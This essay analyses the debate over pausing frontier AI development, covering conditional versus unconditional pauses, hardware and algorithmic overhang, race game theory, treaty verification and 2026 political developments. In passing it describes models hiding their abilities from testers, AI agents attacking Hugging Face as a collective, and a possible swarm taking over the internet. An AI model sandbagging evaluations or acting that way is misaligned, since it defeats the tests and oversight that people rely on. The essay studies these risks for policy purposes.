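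Christiano adds theft to this list. If a foreign state steals a model during an intelligence explosion, the original developer can no longer slow the explosion by stopping its own work, even if it sees its models going wrong. He estimates a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. That is one person's estimate, but Christiano doesn't dismiss tests; ARC Evals, which came up with responsible scaling policies, began as part of his organisation.

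Westover concedes that security could also be a reason to wait. Stronger models might help companies protect their systems, so a company might do better to continue until it has such models and then pause. But someone could steal the models or the research behind them first.

### Would progress catch up after a pause?

Belrose's main worry about a pause was the overhang, the improvement in hardware that would build up while training was paused. The computing power that a dollar buys had doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in a ten-year pause and 256-fold in a twenty-year one. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately use all of it. AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to find and fix a problem in one model before the next arrived. Belrose thought almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI came from sudden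 jumps like this.

For progress to catch up completely after a pause, chips and algorithms would have to keep improving at their usual rate during it. When the pause ended, developers would need enough money, staff and data centres to use those improvements, and rules that let them do so immediately. They would also have to manage without what they would have learned from building models during the pause.

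Suppose governments halt frontier training for two years. Before the halt, training compute was growing 4.2-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate for 2018–2024, and the compute needed for a given level of performance was halving every eight months, an estimate that Carlsmith cites. If both trends had continued for those two years, training compute would have grown 17.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency 8-fold, so effective compute would have grown roughly 141-fold.

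| What continues during the halt | Effective compute waiting at the end | Share of the missed progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No gain | 0% |
| Better chips, at Belrose's rate | 1.7-fold | 11% |
| Better algorithms | 8-fold | 42% |
| Both | 14-fold | 53% |
| Both, and companies build data centres as fast as before | 141-fold | 100% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale, so a fourfold gain counts as two doublings. The hardware overhang that Belrose described accounts for only about a tenth of the missed progress. Algorithms matter more, although they would probably improve more slowly if researchers couldn't try them in large runs. Nearly half of the missed progress depends on whether companies keep buying chips they aren't yet allowed to use for frontier training.

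Patel expects computing infrastructure to build up during a pause. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, instead expects a pause to frighten investors and cause an AI winter, leaving only better chips to drive progress. Both could be right about different pauses. Companies would probably keep building through a six-month halt with a fixed end, but lenders are less likely to finance data centres for frontier training if it might stay halted for ten years. An open-ended moratorium may therefore leave less overhang for each year it lasts than a short pause would.

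Even if AI caught up completely after a pause, it would only reach the level it would have reached without one. The harm would come from catching up too quickly, and governments could reduce it by raising the limit in steps. Belrose replied that politics would probably lead governments to lift the limit hastily or haphazardly. She added that even under a careful schedule, developers' legal access to hardware would grow faster than if there had been no pause.

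Some kinds of pause delay AI progress much more than others. According to the AI Futures Project's modelling, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. This implies that developers recover about 94% of the delay, though Lifland thinks the estimate of two or three days is slightly too low. Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help with AI research. If this applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would push back the full automation of AI research by about two months.

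Limiting research directly has a larger effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's computing that goes into making AI more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, though they think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover. All these figures come from a single group that favours slowing down, and they are very uncertain. But it makes sense that halting only training would achieve the least, since research and chip production would continue.

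A ban on chip production would stop hardware from accumulating, and factories would need time to restart, but algorithms would still improve. If only research were banned, hardware would still accumulate. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would restrict training, chips and research together, so Belrose's objection applies to it much less than to the 2023 open letter.

A conditional pause on training leaves an overhang too. It may leave less if it comes later, because companies will have less room to increase their spending. One participant in an online discussion in April 2023 estimated that the final training run of a leading model cost about $40 million. Big technology companies were worth around $1 trillion at the time, so they could have multiplied their spending many times over, with or without a pause.

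A slowdown would also shrink a different kind of overhang. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) uses the word for gaps that have opened because models are improving so rapidly, such as the gap between what models can do and what people use them for. Thompson thinks closing these gaps would be in the leading companies' commercial interest. Everyone else would also benefit from time to adapt.

### How likely must a missed trigger be?

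Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if nobody stops. Stopping now cuts it to 20%. Stopping later, when safety researchers have better models, cuts it to 12%, but if the trigger fails the risk stays at 30%. If *m* is the chance of a missed trigger, the risk from waiting is

12% × (1 − *m*) + 30% × *m* = 12% + 18% × *m*.

This equals 20% when *m* is 8/18, or about 44%. Waiting is better if a miss is less likely than that, and stopping now is better if it is more likely.

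A miss here means that the later pause fails for any reason. Suppose a test has an 80% chance of finding the danger, and governments then have a 60% chance of acting in time. The later pause works 48% of the time, so the risk from waiting is about 21%, slightly worse than stopping now. If Manheim is right about how slowly governments move, a fairly good test is therefore not enough to make waiting safer.

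Each camp would also change the other numbers:

| Change to the example | Risk if we stop now | Risk if we stop later | Risk if the trigger fails | Waiting is better if a miss is less likely than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 12% | 30% | 44% |
| Today's models teach researchers little, and overhang undoes much of the gain | 27% | 12% | 30% | 83% |
| Today's models are good enough for most safety research | 15% | 12% | 30% | 17% |
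| Models that get past tests are more dangerous than most | 20% | 12% | 45% | 24% |

Shah and Belrose would make the first change, and supporters of a moratorium would make the other two. The last change seems to be at least in the right direction. A model that hides its abilities from testers is probably more dangerous than average, so the cases where the trigger fails are likely to be among the worst.

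The example assumes that an immediate stop would hold. If the stop had only a one-in-four chance of holding, the risk would be 27.5%, and waiting would be better unless the chance of a miss was above 86%.

Belrose would reject the 30%. In the discussion of her essay, she put the existential risk from a technical failure of alignment at 1–2% and the chance that a successful global pause would lead to tyranny at 30–40%. With those numbers, neither pause is worth having. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the stakes of regulating too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating too little, and that a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time. Belrose and Grace disagree so much about the risks on each side that a better estimate of *m* wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

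The example also leaves out the harm from delay. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes that other existential threats add about 0.1%. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence would end both, another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Stopping now reduces the risk by ten points in the example, so even if each year of delay requires a full 1-point reduction, the pause could last ten years before its harm exceeded its benefit.

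### Which 2023 predictions have held up?

Shah expected the will to pause to grow as evidence of danger grew, and it has. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a letter from the summer of 2026 in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, but the US and Chinese governments did not, according to Parekh (2026) in *'All Together Now' in AI*.

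Most of this support is for slowing down or preparing to slow down, which falls short of Shah's pause. Sanders demanded a full stop, but he was responding to an attack that had already happened.

Shah also thought that overhang would matter less for a conditional pause, because progress would be slower by the time it began. That prediction of slower progress has been wrong so far. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer, and time horizons double every 3.6 months in METR's November trend. At that rate, if progress caught up completely after a six-month pause, models would suddenly be able to handle tasks about three times as long. Belrose's expectation of gradual progress has been somewhat more accurate, since the rise in time horizons hasn't been especially jumpy.

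The claim that researchers learn more from stronger models has held up well. For example, they could not have used GPT-4 to study the failures of OpenAI's long-running model. A pause in 2023 would have delayed both those lessons and the dangers.

Manheim was roughly right to guess that the remaining warning signs were less than two years away, as Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards twenty months later. His warning that governments would be slow also looks sound, since more than three years have passed without a treaty. A defender of responsible scaling wrote in 2023 that strong policies needed the force of law before the next two generations of models. Developers have since built those generations, and no government has passed a law that requires a pause when a test finds danger.

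## Could either pause be enforced across companies and countries?

A law can make all the AI companies in one country pause together, but their rivals abroad can keep training. Whether a foreign government matches the pause or takes advantage of it depends on what it thinks it could gain and what it fears could go wrong.

### When would a rival match a pause?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the choice as a game between two states, each of which can race or pause. A state can win safely, lose safely to its rival, or suffer a catastrophe that ruins both. The paper sets the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, a figure taken from surveys of AI researchers, so it is a rough measure of opinion.

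In a simplified version of the game, two equally matched countries compete to build superintelligence. A safe win is worth 100 points and a safe loss is worth nothing. If both pause or both race, each has an even chance of eventually winning. If only one races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is 15% whether one country races or both do.

| What the countries do | Score if a catastrophe costs 100 points | Score if a catastrophe costs 500 points |
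|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50 each | 50 each |
| One races, one pauses | 70 for the racer, −15 for the other | 10 for the racer, −75 for the other |
| Both race | 27.5 each | −32.5 each |

When a catastrophe carries a penalty of 100 points, each country scores higher by racing, whether its rival races or pauses. Both therefore race, although both would score higher if they both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to pause gives little assurance because each side gains by breaking its promise.

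When a catastrophe counts as a loss of 500 points, each country does best by copying the other. A country whose rival has paused gets 50 points by pausing too and only 10 by racing, but if its rival races, it loses less by racing as well. A joint pause can then last without enforcement, provided each side trusts the other to keep to it. If the loss is below about 233 points, or 2.3 times the value of a safe win, a country does better by racing even when its rival has paused.

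A smaller prize makes a pause easier to sustain. If the loser received 30 points because the winner shared the benefits, the change would come at 133 points instead of 233. Roussel and colleagues find the same pattern in their fuller model. They also find that a pause is easier to sustain when states are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence. Rapid progress reduces that uncertainty, so it may strengthen the temptation to race as well as the fear of catastrophe.

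Karnofsky does not think today's race is a prisoner's dilemma, since he expects some companies to treat a leader's pause as an opportunity. This most resembles what Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, in which the leading state pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the trailing state races because it sees a chance to overtake. Offering such a rival a mutual pause would not persuade it to stop, so someone would have to force it or pay it.

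In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about the United States and China. They argue that the race is a trust dilemma, like the 500-point game. A government has a strategic reason to race only if superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage. But a system that powerful would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of, and a nuclear-armed rival might bomb the data centres before it was finished. If the rival could steal the research instead, it would have less reason to attack, but racing would then produce little lead.

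That argument should persuade a leader who thinks control will be difficult, but one who expects it to be easy is still playing something like the 100-point game. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that only Washington has so far promoted the story of a race to superintelligence, which would mean that American fears are partly mistaken. But critics of a moratorium point out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

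Karnofsky was writing about companies, and Katzke and Futerman about states, so both could be right. A government can order its own reluctant companies to stop, as the US government showed in June when it made Anthropic withdraw two models. Nobody can give China or the United States such an order, so a pause covering both countries would require each to be able to check what the other is doing.

### What would an inspector have to check?

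Inspectors enforcing a compute cap look mainly for chips. A few factories make nearly all of the most advanced ones, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Before visiting a site, inspectors can check sales records, electricity use, satellite images and whistleblower reports. Once inside, they have to determine whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one, which is harder than counting them. But a compute cap doesn't require countries to agree on which abilities are dangerous.

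A test-based trigger requires much more verification than an unconditional moratorium. Suppose two countries agree to halt training once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Inspectors would have to know about every capable model, including those a company uses only internally. Testers would need enough access to fine-tune each model, and they would have to test it again after every round of post-training. A country could cheat by handing over a weaker version of its model.

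| | Compute cap | Test-based trigger |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors must find | Large groups of chips | Every capable model, released or not |
| What they must measure | Operations used in training | The most a model can do when testers try hard |
| What governments must agree on first | A number of operations | Tests, pass marks and methods of elicitation |
| How a country could cheat | Hide chips, or split a run among small clusters | Hide a model, or submit a weaker one |
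| What inspectors might reveal | Where data centres are and what they do | What a rival's best models can do |

In an early model of AI races, which Roussel and colleagues build on, teams that know too much about one another's progress may cut corners on safety. Sharing test results could therefore speed up a race before any test triggers a pause.

A cap is easier to verify than a test-based treaty. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are to be sure that nobody has a hidden model, so a trustworthy test-based treaty needs most of the equipment and inspections that a cap does, as well as the tests. Peter Barnett similarly argues in *The Closing Window* that governments need largely the same equipment and inspections to slow or steer AI as to halt it. Governments could skip most of this if they accepted companies' own reports of their results, but they would have much less assurance.

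A test-based trigger is probably easier to agree on, because it need not stop any training on the day governments sign. Sixteen companies accepted roughly this kind of commitment in Seoul, while no government has accepted a cap like the one in the treaty proposals. Part of the appeal is that signatories can put off setting the thresholds, but they would then be negotiating them when one side had a valuable new model at stake.

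Companies have the same trouble checking on one another. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay, for example, depend on evidence about its competitors that it may not be able to get. An inspector with legal powers could supply some of that evidence.

### How the proposed treaty would work

Scher and colleagues designed their treaty for countries that don't trust each other. To enforce its ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, its approval rule for runs above 10²² FLOP and its limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, the member countries would:

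1. Find the chips that already exist. Police and intelligence agencies would search for them, because a voluntary register would leave China suspecting that the United States was hiding chips, and the other way round.
2. Follow every new chip from the factory, so that none reached an unmonitored site.
3. Inspect the data centres. Inspectors would have continuous physical access at first. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later take over some of this work.
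4. Restrict research that would make the compute limits useless, and check on the relatively few people able to do it.
5. Act against violators and countries outside the treaty. They would begin with export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and could go on to disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

The United States and China could each run their own checks and also use those of a shared technical body. The treaty allows harmless narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

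Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead and that inspections might expose sensitive information. They believe the treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it soon, but admit that the political will does not exist. They therefore suggest working toward the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

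Running at half speed, 64 H100s can do 10²⁴ FLOP in a year and would cost about $2 million at 2025 prices. A run ten times as large would need 640 chips, at about $20 million. A government could probably hide either run. A frontier run on 10,000 H100s would cost over $300 million in chips alone and require a much more conspicuous building. Inspectors are therefore much more likely to catch an attempt to reach the frontier than a small breach of the cap. The low cap provides some safety margin for small breaches, but better algorithms would use it up.

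Al Ramiah and colleagues would build more of the enforcement into the chips and their sale. Governments would keep a registry of advanced chips, and cloud companies would check the identity of anyone renting a lot of computing power, as banks do with customers. In one design, each chip is sealed in with a small supervising processor that issues a digital receipt for every piece of work. Inspectors add up the receipts to find the total compute that went into a model.

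One proposed licensing scheme would stop a chip when its licensed operations run out, even without an internet connection. Intel already uses software to switch on extra features in some processors after sale, so the basic idea is familiar. The regulator could refuse a licence for a chip moved to a banned country, or refuse all licences to start a general pause.

Some of their other ideas look weaker, such as limiting the speed of the links between chips to stop people from joining many chips into one large cluster. Researchers at DeepMind showed in 2025 that they could train large models with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and get comparable results.

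Model locking is the mechanism that best suits a test-based pause. The chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, so that nobody could run the model elsewhere until an outside body had assessed it and issued a key. Locking would not stop the developer from misusing the model inside its own secure facility. Chip makers might also need up to five years to develop it.

### Secret projects and countries outside the agreement

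The obvious way to break a cap is to train in secret. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet, though governments may build them as they recognize AI's importance. Barnett warns that governments that expect a ban might also stockpile chips. Military data centres are a particular problem because a country may refuse to admit foreign inspectors even if it is complying with the cap.

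Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, since Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The precedent is encouraging, but AI would be harder to inspect, because inspectors can count missiles, whereas the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. If countries could not trust any monitoring of that work, they might have to switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. A shutdown would be much easier to check, but it would also take away the benefits of existing AI.

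A partial version might be more acceptable. In an online reply to one of Amodei's essays, a safety researcher suggested that each side could destroy a large fraction of its computing power. Inspectors could confirm the destruction without learning what anyone had been training. This would slow progress but not pause it completely, and it wouldn't affect chips that a country had already hidden.

A pause would also have to reach countries that hadn't joined. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing to stop other countries, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. An agreement limited to those two countries would gain valuable time, but far less than the decades the treaty might need.

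They expect the two powers to bring in nearly everyone else through pressure and rewards, such as access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. That may become harder, because in July China founded its own AI body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its 29 member countries include none of the major Western democracies, according to Roytburg (2026), *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Countries that refused to sign a treaty would see it as such an instrument if it kept chips from them.

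Based on the payoff table, rewards seem to deserve as much attention as threats. A country that shares in the benefits of AI without racing has more to lose by breaking an agreement. Sanctions make cheating less worthwhile, but only if someone discovers it.

### Would enforcement take a surveillance state?

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wanted an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. According to Constantin, he would have exempted narrow systems such as DeepMind's protein-folding model AlphaFold, and companies could have kept selling access to their existing models. Hendrycks said he had once favoured narrow technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years. Max Hodak objected in November that a training ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state", though the proposal he was answering was narrower than that phrase suggests.

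The government could monitor the few data centres large enough for such runs without monitoring ordinary people. Scher and colleagues note that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities, controls exports and restricts publication of some nuclear research. They propose narrowly limiting each authority's powers, sharing control among several countries and making the system as open as possible.

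But their treaty goes well beyond large data centres. Officials would search for clusters that a small company could afford, and interview researchers about their work. If people learned to train dangerous models across many small sites, governments might also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, one of the responses Barnett lists. With better algorithms, the rules could eventually apply to home computers, but Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

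Hodak's description therefore seems exaggerated for a pause of a few years on the largest training runs. It is more plausible for a pause of several decades, especially if research continues. Restricting research would reduce the need to monitor computers, but it would require monitoring researchers.

Belrose was more pessimistic, giving a 30–40% chance that a successful global pause would lead to tyranny. Scher and colleagues reply that racing carries a greater risk of tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence it could control, they argue, the most powerful technology in the world might belong to one to ten people. That is a serious danger, but their comparison depends on one developer getting far ahead. Someone who expects several companies to stay roughly level would worry less about that danger and more about a permanent inspectorate.

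A conditional pause avoids much of this intrusion until a test triggers it. After that, it would require at least as much intrusion as a cap, because governments would also have to keep track of the dangerous model that triggered the pause.

### Preparations that could come too late

Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and classifies them by how hard they would be to undo.

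| How hard to undo | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 5 | Better algorithms; training or releasing a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult | 6 | Untracked chips; training across scattered sites; an economy that depends on AI |
| Reversible | 4 | Companies' political influence; refusal to accept inspectors |

The reversible problems are mostly political. A government that refuses to admit inspectors this year can change its mind next year, but an algorithm stays available once it is published. This makes the current lack of political will less of a reason to give up than it might seem, and it makes delay more harmful.

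Barnett wants governments to prepare now without halting anything, because people may not recognise the point of no return in advance. Governments would locate existing chips and crack down on smuggling. New chips would work only if they reported their location. Small customers would rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips, and chipmaking equipment would go only to countries likely to accept inspections. Governments could also station permanent inspectors at AI companies, as the American nuclear regulator does at power plants.

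Barnett works for the institute that advocates the treaty, and as expected, his preparations suit a compute cap. Most of them would be just as useful for a conditional pause. They have drawbacks, since foreign buyers may not want to depend on chips that another government can locate, but they are reasonable steps for anyone who thinks a pause might someday be necessary.

### How far have governments moved?

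By December 2026 the United States and China were talking about AI, but they had not announced any limit on training. Trump and Xi agreed in May to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). At the first talks, in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security.

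Trump was less enthusiastic in public. That same week he told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". The two governments still agreed by the end of the week to set up a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

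The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how this would work.

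On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and is kept out of the hands of bad actors.

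None of the four is a pause. The ability to step in could support a pause, and independent checks could provide the evidence for a conditional one, but the announcement sets no threshold at which a developer would have to stop. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these could be more specific.

Burnham will struggle to get even this much. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), summarising a Politico report, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Britain is putting the international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so a failure at the G20 would delay British rules as well.

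The incident channel and the proposed compact resemble the early stages that Scher and colleagues recommend. They are also close to what Amodei asked the Security Council for in September. He wanted countries to start with something everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify one another's promises, and finally set up a global alert system.

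Chips become important at the verification stage. Xi's main requests in September included looser American controls on chip exports, so Washington could offer to loosen them in return for inspections. But more chips in China would make cheating easier if the inspections failed. For now the United States is moving toward stricter controls, and it tightened them just before the Shenzhen meeting.

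## Which proposal has won support since 2023?

In 2023, advocates of responsible scaling expected conditional pauses to appeal to people who would reject an immediate stop, and they expected company policies to lead to regulation. They were roughly right about the appeal of conditional pauses, but company policies have mostly not led to regulation so far. By late 2026, the idea with the most powerful backers was a managed slowdown, which is neither an evaluation-triggered pause nor an unconditional moratorium.

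### The bet on consensus

Holden Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that, if it were up to him, the world would immediately pause AI training and work on chips and algorithms. The pause might last decades, with small steps forward whenever the risk was negligible.

But Karnofsky doubted that anyone could build a big coalition for such a pause. Some people thought the dangers were far-fetched. Others expected safety work to keep up, partly because researchers would have better models to study. Others thought the risk was real but small, and cared more about keeping the United States ahead. He thought all of them should be able to support pausing development only under stated conditions, and that a broader consensus would make well-designed regulation easier to win. The coalition could tighten the conditions later. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and,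 through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

His view of a less complete moratorium depended on how much support it had. He thought a US law against training above the existing frontier would probably be good if the public broadly backed it, even with weak enforcement at first and no foreign partners. But he thought a pause would be bad if it rested on executive orders the next president was likely to overturn.

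Paul Christiano made a similar case that October. He thought a very good RSP could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. But he also thought that voluntary policies could not replace regulation and that the public should demand more safety than companies would offer. He thought a durable, global and well-enforced pause that covered hardware would reduce the risk further, but he expected it to be costly and politically difficult, so he didn't want it to be the only option.

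### Did responsible scaling weaken the case for stopping?

Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, thought this kind of pragmatism was doing damage. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), he and his co-author, Gabe, accused many people in AI safety of publicly promoting RSPs while privately believing that progress towards human-level AI should stop. When they asked politicians and investors for a moratorium, they often heard that most of the safety community disagreed. They also complained that Dario Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to frame a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position.

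Leahy and Gabe's accusation of lying was too strong. As one reader replied, someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15. The two had also challenged people who wanted a stop to say so publicly, and by the end of that month both Christiano and Karnofsky had written that an immediate pause would be best in an ideal world.

Their practical complaint is harder to dismiss. A commenter on Hubinger's essay feared that it would make policymakers too optimistic about responsible scaling policies (RSPs), and argued that a moratorium becomes less realistic each time a respected group calls it unrealistic. Hubinger replied that he welcomed efforts to win stronger measures and didn't think pauses or pause advocacy were bad, but he considered RSPs the most effective way he knew to get a pause.

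In February 2026, a critic of Anthropic's new policy estimated that about 60% of the talent and funding in AI safety had gone into plans built on evaluations and company commitments. Another participant in the discussion thought this was too high, since many researchers had worked on understanding and reducing misalignment instead. Nobody can know what the people working on evaluation-based plans would have achieved by campaigning for a moratorium. But if the estimate is even roughly right, few people were working on a moratorium, so the camp's lack of success is weaker evidence against its proposal than it looks.

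### What became law

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that several recent state laws require companies to publish descriptions of their safety practices, and California can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. None of these laws requires a developer to stop training when a test finds a danger. The European Union's 2025 code of practice comes closest to such a requirement. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and signatories agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Signing is optional, and each company defines what risks it will accept.

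By June 2026, four months after giving up its own promise to pause, Anthropic was arguing that transparency was no longer enough. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

That decision started an argument on the discussion site LessWrong about which side had judged politicians correctly. The critic who gave the 60% estimate wrote that politicians had shown much less interest in conditional regulation than in regulating risk directly or setting compute thresholds, which need no elaborate testing. Karnofsky disagreed. He had seen almost no interest in limiting the size of training runs, only in making developers report the large ones. He admitted that some of the original hopes for RSPs now looked untenable, but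 thought the "pause now" movement had even more reason to reconsider.

Karnofsky seems right about the laws that existed then, because a compute threshold that triggers paperwork is very different from a compute cap. The critic replied that political support for slowing down was still about what they had expected in 2023, perhaps a little higher, because they had never expected much.

Hubinger had always said that RSPs would work by becoming regulation, but he conceded that this was now "extremely unlikely to happen". He wrote that people should therefore put less weight on his original argument, and that Anthropic's new policy relied on transparency instead. Another participant told the critic that the critic's view of RSPs had aged better than the participant's own.

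Supporters of evaluation-triggered pauses won wide agreement on publishing thresholds and reports, but not on the pause itself. They still got more of what they wanted into law than supporters of an unconditional moratorium did.

### What do voters want?

Opinion polls show much more support for restraint than legislatures have. They don't show which kind of pause people prefer, because the questions differ so much:

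| Poll of US adults | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023, more than 20,000 people | Support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, after a description of the open letter | 69% in favour |
| Gallup, spring 2025, about 3,000 people | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% for the rules |
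| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025, 2,000 people | How, if at all, developers should pursue superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

Gallup asked about keeping safety rules, which many people who oppose any pause would support because such rules need not stop any training run. The 64% includes both people who want superhuman AI proven safe first and people who would never allow it. The institute that commissioned that poll campaigns for a prohibition. YouGov mentioned technology leaders' fears before asking its question, which probably raised support.

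None of the three polls offered a choice between stopping now and waiting for a bad test result, and they included little information about costs. In the discussion of Karnofsky's 2023 essay, one reader thought the public would back a strongly enforced global pause. Another doubted that support would survive a pause of more than ten years that included hardware, because such a pause would effectively dismantle companies such as Nvidia. A poll that described those losses would be a much better guide to whether a moratorium could last.

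### The calls of autumn 2026

Pressure from inside the industry grew quickly in September. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reports that his announcement had received 172 million views.

That month, after the attack on Hugging Face, Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause. He had already asked for a moratorium on new data centres in December 2025. His call gave the unconditional camp the support of one of America's best-known politicians, though Patel thought the timing was wrong.

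Amodei argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatically devoted collective. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

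Amodei still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, by contrast, were an almost endless source of insight, and he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Shah's old argument for a later pause, except that Amodei wanted a slower pace instead. His plan had three steps:

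1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination may be illegal without government support.
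3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the call for a slowdown the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Their support was meaningful but easy to give, since the demanding part of the plan could not begin until competitors and governments agreed on it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dissented, and officials in Washington called the whole thing a hoax, according to Parekh.

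Dave Karpf, a media scholar who has long studied technology executives' manifestos, believed that Amodei was sincere but didn't think he should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, which was then winning the race, and that the company could revise any part that got in its way. He noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

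Karpf's best point is that the evaluators would struggle to stay independent of Anthropic. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Karpf argued that an evaluator who did similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for one of those jobs, while an evaluator who earned as much would probably depend on funders with a stake in the company. He thought the result would resemble the relationship between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop the energy company's fraud.

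But the first results, which METR published in November, included findings unfavorable to Anthropic. One was that the company's August report had understated how fast its research was accelerating. Still, Anthropic decided what METR could publish, and one candid report doesn't show that evaluators will stay independent for years. Amodei had also asked governments to make the arrangement compulsory for other companies, so he and Karpf disagree more about who should write the law than about whether one is needed.

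At a New York conference on 18 November, Dan Hendrycks went further and called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. According to Constantin, he had advised several AI companies on safety until hours before. Hendrycks said the US midterm elections had shown how strongly voters felt about AI, and that politicians in Washington could now discuss a pause openly.

He also suggested that companies could use a pause to make existing models more reliable and secure, close jailbreaks and backdoors, and help patch critical infrastructure. Most of that work does not require a stronger model. But it would probably take months or a few years, so it is a better argument for a temporary pause than for an indefinite one.

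### How does a slowdown differ from a pause?

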